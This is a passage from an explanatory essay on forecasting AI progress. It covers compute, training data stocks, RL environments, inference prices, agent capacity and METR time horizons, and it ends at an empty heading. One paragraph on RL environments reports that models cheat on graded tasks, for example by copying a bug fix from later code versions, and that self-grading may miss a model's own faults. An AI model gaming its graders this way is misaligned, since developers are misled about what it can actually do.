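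Forethought used the first version of Gundlach's numbers to estimate the compute-equivalent gain between 2017 and 2025. The gain was 21,400-fold with compute rising as it did, but 155-fold with every model held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers. The compute needed for the same result halved about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second.

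Less compute could also make improvements harder to find. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps only large models may look useless in these tests. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that looked good in small models but failed in large ones. Developers therefore need large experiments to tell which ideas are worth keeping.

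Progress may depend less on growing compute than the history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. With a fixed supply of compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do. They might find fewer improvements that way, but nobody has tried it with the staff and budgets of the leading companies.

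Forecasters also risk counting the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a fourfold gain a year, including better ways of running models on the hardware. Byrnes gives the example of a developer that buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40% because the chips wait for each other, and then rewrites its software to get back to 60%. The engineers could fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But a forecaster who assumes constant utilisation has already included it in the growth of physical compute, and would count it twice by adding it to algorithmic progress.

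## How training data has grown and improved

Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may really come from better training data. Data could also hold training back, because larger models need more text to learn from. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the most efficient amount of data *D* grows with the square root of training compute *C*:

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

If compute grows fivefold a year, the data needed under the scaling rule grows about 2.2-fold. A training run as large as Grok 4's would need about 41 trillion tokens, or 33 trillion English words. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the rule requires, because a smaller model costs less to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B with about ten times the rule's ratio of tokens to parameters.

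Epoch AI finds that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, based on models going back to 2010. Growth among recent large models has been slower. From GPT-3 to Alibaba's Qwen3, the number of training tokens rose 97-fold in just under five years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Growth then seems to have stopped among developers that publish their token counts. The newer figures below come from Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

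| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.37 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 20 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |

Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the larger figure may be unreliable. The leading developers of closed models rarely publish token counts, and their datasets could be larger than any in the table.

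### The stock of human text

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They started with the web pages in Google's index, which they estimated at about 250 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they reached a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

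Much of this text is too poor to train on. *Will we run out of data?* estimates that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, and that training on the usable part more than once makes it equivalent to three to five times as much text. If 20% is usable and repetition makes it equivalent to four times as much, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. The paper's 2024 summary estimates the stock at 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

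Villalobos and colleagues then forecast that, if trends continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, they would reach the limit in 2027.

The original forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was wrong. It was based on an assumed stock of about 10 trillion tokens, half of them from sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could train better models than those sources.

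The revised forecast now looks too early as well, at least for developers that publish their figures. If datasets had kept growing at the measured rate of 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the largest would now hold about 150 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion is about a tenth of the effective stock, and developers include some machine-written text in such totals. The estimate of the stock could still be right, because the forecast date also depended on how fast demand grew. If growth resumed at the old rate, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years.

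Some kinds of text are already hard to get. About 79% of large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, according to Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026), and Reddit charges about $60 million a year for access to its discussions. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that AI companies are buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026).

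### Ways around the limit

Developers can repeat text, but the forecast already includes that, and each extra pass improves a model less. They can also keep adding parameters without adding text. In the scaling formula, this reduces the error from limited model size but not the error from limited data. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding parameters this way could deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before progress levelled off.

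Filtering makes each token more useful. In one experiment, a model performed best after researchers discarded 90% of the raw web text, and repeating the remaining tenth worked as well as adding the rest back. But a stricter filter leaves less text. Nvidia balanced quality and quantity by training Nemotron 3 Ultra first on 15 trillion varied tokens, then on 5 trillion higher-quality ones. Training sets gain new text slowly. Of the 25 trillion tokens used to train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia counted just over 3 trillion as new since the previous generation.

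Images and video could add the equivalent of about 1,650 trillion tokens. If they were as useful as text, they would roughly quadruple the stock on the indexed web, which would delay the limit by only about 20 months at the old growth rate. That estimate counts an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, a poor measure of how much a model learns from it. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, then added about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text to make its successor, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026). The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that training on images and text together improved the model's abilities in both.

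Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that stored emails contain 1,200 trillion tokens and instant messages 650 trillion. Training on this text would violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold the messages. Paying people to write new text would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million full-time typists would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

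Models produce text far more cheaply than people do. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But if each generation of models learns mainly from the previous generation's output, rare facts and styles disappear and the text becomes more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the risk. DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of the web pages it collects.

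Synthetic text works better when developers base it on real material and aim it at a particular weakness. Nvidia had models write new questions in the style of public benchmarks, using only the benchmarks' training examples, and tested the effect over 100 billion tokens of extra training. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. The GPQA gain may partly reflect practice with the test's format, so it doesn't show that the model became much better at science.

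Distillation needs a good teacher model, and developers can train their own. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then had a single model write its own answers and trained it to match the probabilities the specialists gave to each next token. Nvidia did the same with more than ten specialists. The specialists' training produces the new abilities, and distillation combines them in one model.

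### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for a large share of recent algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained on carefully made data, also perform well for their size. AI companies spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled examples, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

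The comparison with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of any one factor. According to Epoch AI's list, the largest Qwen3 model used 18 times as many tokens and about six times as much training compute as the largest Llama 2 model. The Qwen3 model also has a mixture-of-experts design, which Llama 2 lacks.

Millidge proposed a better test: training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. It combined a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and reached the conclusion in its title. But its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4's training run. If the advantage of a better design grows with scale, runs that small would miss much of it. The experiment also couldn't compare models by their loss on one fixed text, because a model predicts text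 best when the text resembles its training data. The result therefore depends on which other tests were chosen.

There is also evidence on the other side. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data themselves, but they cite research in which most datasets differed only moderately in their effect on test scores. Epoch AI notes in its review of the debate that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimated that better algorithms alone were worth a doubling of compute every nine months in image recognition. That is an older field, so the estimate is weak evidence about today's language models.

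Millidge's case is strongest for 2025, when growth in training compute explains little of the rapid progress. No study has measured how much data and algorithms each contribute to progress in frontier-scale models.

If Millidge is right, slower growth in compute would hurt progress less than the scale-dependent account implies, because developers could keep buying and making better data. But progress would be uneven, with the largest gains in subjects that developers pay to cover. Millidge concludes that if models need experts to prepare examples of every skill, they may still lack the general ability to learn that people have.

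### Reinforcement-learning environments

Developers can also have a model generate its own training data by attempting tasks in a reinforcement-learning environment. This is a setting in which the model can act, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a copy of a booking website. Each task comes with an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result, so the developer doesn't have to supply a solution.

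Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry about these environments in work published in January 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that more than 35 companies have been founded to build environments and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. That is a lot to spend on data, but far less than the $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2026.

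Training a model on a reinforcement learning (RL) task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens each time. At $15 per million tokens, one round costs $480, and using the task five times costs $2,400. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, argues that developers should pay for good ones because a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. Developers may pay less than $15 per million tokens to run their own models, which would weaken the argument.

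The same example shows how developers can use compute to produce training data. With tasks at $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 of them. In one round of 64 attempts at each task, the model would generate 16 trillion tokens, nearly half as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Unlike ordinary synthetic text, these attempts come with a record of which ones worked, which is information the model didn't have. Developers can also save the successful attempts to train other models.

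A task is useful only while it is neither too hard nor too easy, because a model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 6%. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches around 70%. As models improve, developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks.

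The main bottleneck is making more tasks without lowering their quality. Experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard, and many website copies have too many bugs to be useful. Models can now produce some environments. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four automatic methods each needed about 200 candidates and 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 environments that passed verification. At Mechanize's token price, that is less than 50 cents per environment. These tasks could ease the shortage, but passing verification doesn't guarantee that training on them will improve a frontier model.

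Environments work best where a program can reliably tell success from failure, but models still find ways to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug may look through later versions of the code and copy the fix. Automatic tests can confirm that a program works without showing that it is well designed, and judging the quality of a business plan or an essay is even harder.

For work that is hard to check, DeepSeek has the model grade attempts against written criteria, and trains it to grade better at the same time. This needs few human judgements, but the model may overlook the same faults that it makes in its own writing. If so, more compute would produce more work that scores well, whether or not a person would find it better.

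## Compute spent on running models

Reinforcement learning improves a model largely by teaching it to make good use of longer answers, so developers have to spend more compute each time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI accepts this part of Ord's argument but disputes how long developers will need the extra compute.

At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters spends about 10¹⁴ FLOP on a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much. Reasoning uses this compute again for every question, and 50 billion answers with reasoning would use as much as Grok 4's entire one-time training run.

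### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, which limits how many steps of a problem it can complete before producing the next token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because later tokens can build on results already written. The model can also detect a mistake and try a different approach.

Developers can instead run several attempts in parallel and choose among them by taking the most common answer, testing each answer with a program or asking another model to judge. They can also have several agents work on parts of a job at the same time, with one agent dividing the work and combining the results. Reasoning for longer makes the user wait, while parallel attempts take about as long as a single one.

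OpenAI brought long reasoning into wide use in September 2024 with o1. On the chart that Ord studied, each tenfold increase in run-time compute added about 30 points to o1's score. These gains must soon shrink, since another fivefold increase at the same rate would take the score past 100%.

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. The gain was equivalent to using about ten times more training compute. That is close to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in small models, but far below the 352-fold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for typical models of 2023. The comparison also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

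The wider speed-up coincided only roughly with the release of o1. In one analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, five months before o1 appeared. But the data are noisy, so this date could easily be a few months off.

### Where the gains flatten

Repeated attempts help much less when a model keeps failing at the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, gives scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The last column shows what four attempts would achieve if every attempt at every task had the same, independent chance of success:

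| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

Sol, the older model, fails 44.1% of first attempts. It failed four times in a row on 31.3% of tasks, compared with the 3.8% (0.441⁴) expected if attempts were independent, so it probably solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. With three more attempts, Sol solved 29% of the tasks it had failed at first, while Astra solved 93% of its own, so the better model also gained more from trying again.

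Giving a model more time for each attempt also has limits. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so no available setting gave Sol a higher score.

These differences make single scores hard to compare. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine if, at a reasonable budget, extra spending hardly changes it. When the score rises steeply with spending, a useful measure has to account for the amount spent.

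### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

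*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that list prices per token halve every 1.1 years for cheap models. For flagship models, an exponential decline explains only about 3% of the variation in price.

| What the price buys | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| A given score, just after a model first reaches it | 75× |
| A given score, on average | 13× |
| A given score, two years later | 4.7× |
| A token from a cheap model | 1.9× |
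| A token from a mid-priced model | 1.6× |
| A token from a flagship model | No clear trend |

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls faster than the price of tokens because users can switch to a smaller model once it can match a larger one. Developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones, improve the software that runs models, and buy chips that do more work per dollar. Models also learn to reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost almost three times as much, so the total cost fell threefold instead of more than eightfold.

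Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, which would explain why prices fall fastest at first.

No cheaper model can match the best model's performance, and developers tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models and allow longer reasoning. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Three and a half years later, GPT-6 Astra cost $20 for the same mix, a drop of less than half. A reasoning model may also generate many more tokens per answer. Du finds that reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models, on average.

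*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the benchmarks with the best models stayed the same or rose. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage would make frontier models more expensive and move everyday users to smaller ones.

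The fall in benchmark prices probably overstates how much cheaper finished work has become for employers. Heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, and benchmark prices exclude the time people spend checking and fixing results. Investors may also be covering part of the cost, which lets companies cut prices without becoming more efficient.

### Suleyman's 900-fold fall

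Suleyman writes that the cost of running some models has fallen by a factor of up to 900 per year. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which measured the price per token of models that could match a chosen older model on a benchmark. Across six benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the older model. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

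The 900-fold case concerns the same science questions, but with GPT-4o as the model to match. Epoch AI's data for it contain four record-setting prices from 2024:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December | $0.12 |

The line fitted through these prices falls about 53-fold in seven months, which would compound to roughly 900-fold in a year, though no price in the data for this case fell that much. The result also depends heavily on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that may be better at exam questions than at other work.

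Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Epoch has since called the study poor evidence for today's models, because the study doesn't account for reasoning models, which use more tokens, and its results are unusually easy to skew with models trained to do well on benchmarks. The 13-fold average is a better guide because it counts the cost of the whole answer.

### Why memory and links matter more for agents

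The total capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the finding, gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity to run agents.

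Li (2026) measured capacity with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Li designed the index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, to account for memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. In the modelled job, each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier context that the system has already processed and stored, and adds about 1,000 new tokens.

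Memory limits how fast a chip can run a model because the chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored context for every new token, as Srivastava, Modi and colleagues explain. Suppose a chip has 300 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes a second. The model takes up 40 gigabytes, and each agent's context takes up 5. With one agent, the chip reads 45 gigabytes per token and can produce at most 178 tokens a second. With 50 agents, it reads the parameters once for all of them but each context separately, for a total of 290 gigabytes. Each agent then gets about 28 tokens a second, and the chip produces nearly 1,400 in total. The remaining memory can hold only two more agents' contexts, and faster arithmetic would not increase the chip's output.

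Agents need a lot of memory because they work through many turns and reuse long contexts. Spreading a large model across more chips leaves more memory on each one for contexts, but the chips must exchange data for every token. Nvidia attributes much of the advantage of its GB300 system to the links that join 72 chips.

On Epoch AI's index, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, though its lead in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. By mid-2026, GB300s and the other chips in Nvidia's Blackwell generation provided about 73% of the world's agent capacity, but only 50% of its peak computing speed.

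The advantage depends on the job. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve while meeting set speed targets. In its test with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 41-fold difference, compared with 8-fold on the index. A chip that can barely meet the speed targets will serve very few agents, which may explain part of the gap. The test's requests were also shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens.

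The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output. The growth rate would still hold if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but software for newer chips may need more time to catch up.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 brought an eightfold gain per chip, but moving next to the VR200 should bring a gain of only about 2.2-fold.

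### From chips to hundreds of millions of agents

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents this hardware could run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model such as the one behind Claude Code. Because high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, they used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run.

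With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the 1.9 billion figure as the upper bound.

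If each GB300 runs 57.5 DeepSeek agents, as the test by Artificial Analysis suggests, 1.9 billion agents need roughly 33 million chips. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had supplied only 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025.

| | Most capable models | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 33–167 million | 1.9 billion |
| Equivalent in full-time working hours | 140–700 million people | 8 billion people |
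| Agents per chip, if there are 33 million chips | 1–5 | 57.5 |

The fivefold range for the most capable models is unsurprising, since their developers don't publish how large they are. Agents on long projects may also use more context than those in the test, so fewer would fit on each chip. And the hardware will start running later than estimated if data centres are not ready for it.

The largest assumption is that all the chips run agents all the time, but developers also need chips for training and experiments. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers, the agents would supply the hours of 28 million to 140 million workers. That would still be large compared with the United States' knowledge workforce of about 100 million.

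It is uncertain whether customers would pay for so much work. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute, sold at current prices, would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand would have to grow even faster, prices would have to fall, or some of the chips would sit idle.

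### Why many copies do not equal one better worker

Counting hours treats a million agents as a million separate workers. That is reasonable for independent jobs, such as answering customers or translating documents, where twice as many agents finish twice as much. But on a single hard problem, some steps must wait for others, and somebody has to combine the results. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses. On SRE-Bench, four attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the tasks, while a single attempt by GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0%.

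In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that extra agents mostly add speed and help much less with harder problems. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows with the tenth root, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. Naam finds that results from large teams often flatten even faster than that, but acknowledges that there have been few experiments.

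Running many copies of a model can make up for its limited ability when a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the model has no chance of success, more copies won't help. If a person has to judge the attempts instead, at ten minutes each, checking all 5,000 takes 833 hours.

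The best example of many agents succeeding together is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run, for a combined running time of up to a century. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much each additional one contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents and see how far it got.

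## The length of tasks that AI can finish

More agents can do more jobs at once, but a long project also needs agents that can finish a single long task. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of that ability, measures it in hours of human work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used in the first half of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. Each task comes with complete instructions and a program that marks the result as success or failure.

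To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates instead.

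An AI agent then attempts the same tasks with the same instructions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check for cheating before METR finalizes the scores.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results. It relates the probability of success *P* to the logarithm of the human time *t*, and works out to:

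*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The exponent *s* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*s*).

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two horizons imply that *s* is about 0.58. On that curve, the model should succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

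A time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. The human times are for someone new to the work, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a single thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

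A model can have a 50% success rate because it reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seconds to sixteen hours

Time horizons have grown enormously since the first version of ChatGPT. Most of these figures come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last is METR's:

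| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured May 2026 | 16 hours or more |

METR's original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In early 2026, METR revised its tasks, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The trend since 2023 became steeper:

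| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023, which is partly why the first row didn't change. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the line between them steeper, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks affects the measured pace, but every version shows faster growth in recent years than over the whole period.

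Even the longer task set was too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places the result at the upper edge of METR's range. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few remained. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved at least some of the time.

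### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a harder set of tasks. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks that AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

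Those two findings fit the earlier results. Starting from 16 hours in May and doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), the horizon would have reached about 35 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September, close to a 40-hour week. That rate means tenfold growth a year and lies between METR's earlier rates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the trend has continued without clearly speeding up.

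METR also tested judgement, because automatically scored tasks leave most of it out. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

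These tests are closer to the work of directing a project than the coding tasks are. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and notice how a test could mislead. No program can score those judgments, so developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to make models better at them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

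Two tests of judgement are a small sample, though, and the first relies on the standards of one organisation's staff. The significance of a count of zero depends on how often the same researchers would accept a human colleague's design. Still, the results show that a working-week horizon on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

Even on technical work, the result depends on where the tasks come from. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed only 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October.

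### From sixteen hours to a working month

At 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, a working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon requires a 10.4-fold increase, or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 24 months at the older pace of seven months per doubling. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2027 or spring 2028.

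The dates move when the agent has to be more reliable. METR's chart puts Mythos Preview at about four hours at 80% success, by the reading of Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From there a month is 5.4 doublings away:

| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
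| 80% | 4 hours | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |

The stricter standard adds two doublings, which together take seven months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. These figures hold if both horizons grow at the same rate, as METR has found so far.

Horizons are even shorter at higher success rates. Horizons of 16 and four hours imply that *s* equals 1, which would put Mythos Preview's 90% horizon at 1 hour 47 minutes and its 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks. The success rate people need affects how much they have to supervise. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful if somebody can spot a failure in a minute and start again. If a failure is serious or hard to notice, people will either check everything or give the agent much shorter tasks.

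Starting the projection from Astra gives an earlier date for a one-month horizon. If Astra's working week means 40 hours at 50% success, only 2.1 doublings remain. They would take about seven months from September 2026 at the fast pace and 14 at the slow one, so the horizon would reach a month during 2027 at either pace.

These projections provide some of the support that Suleyman's essay omitted for its forecast of "months long projects". Between May 2026 and the end of 2028, even the seven-month trend would raise the 50% horizon from 16 hours to more than 370, or just over two working months. The 80% horizon would reach only about 93 hours. Both figures apply to tasks like METR's, which have complete instructions and results that a program can check.

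### How reliable the numbers are

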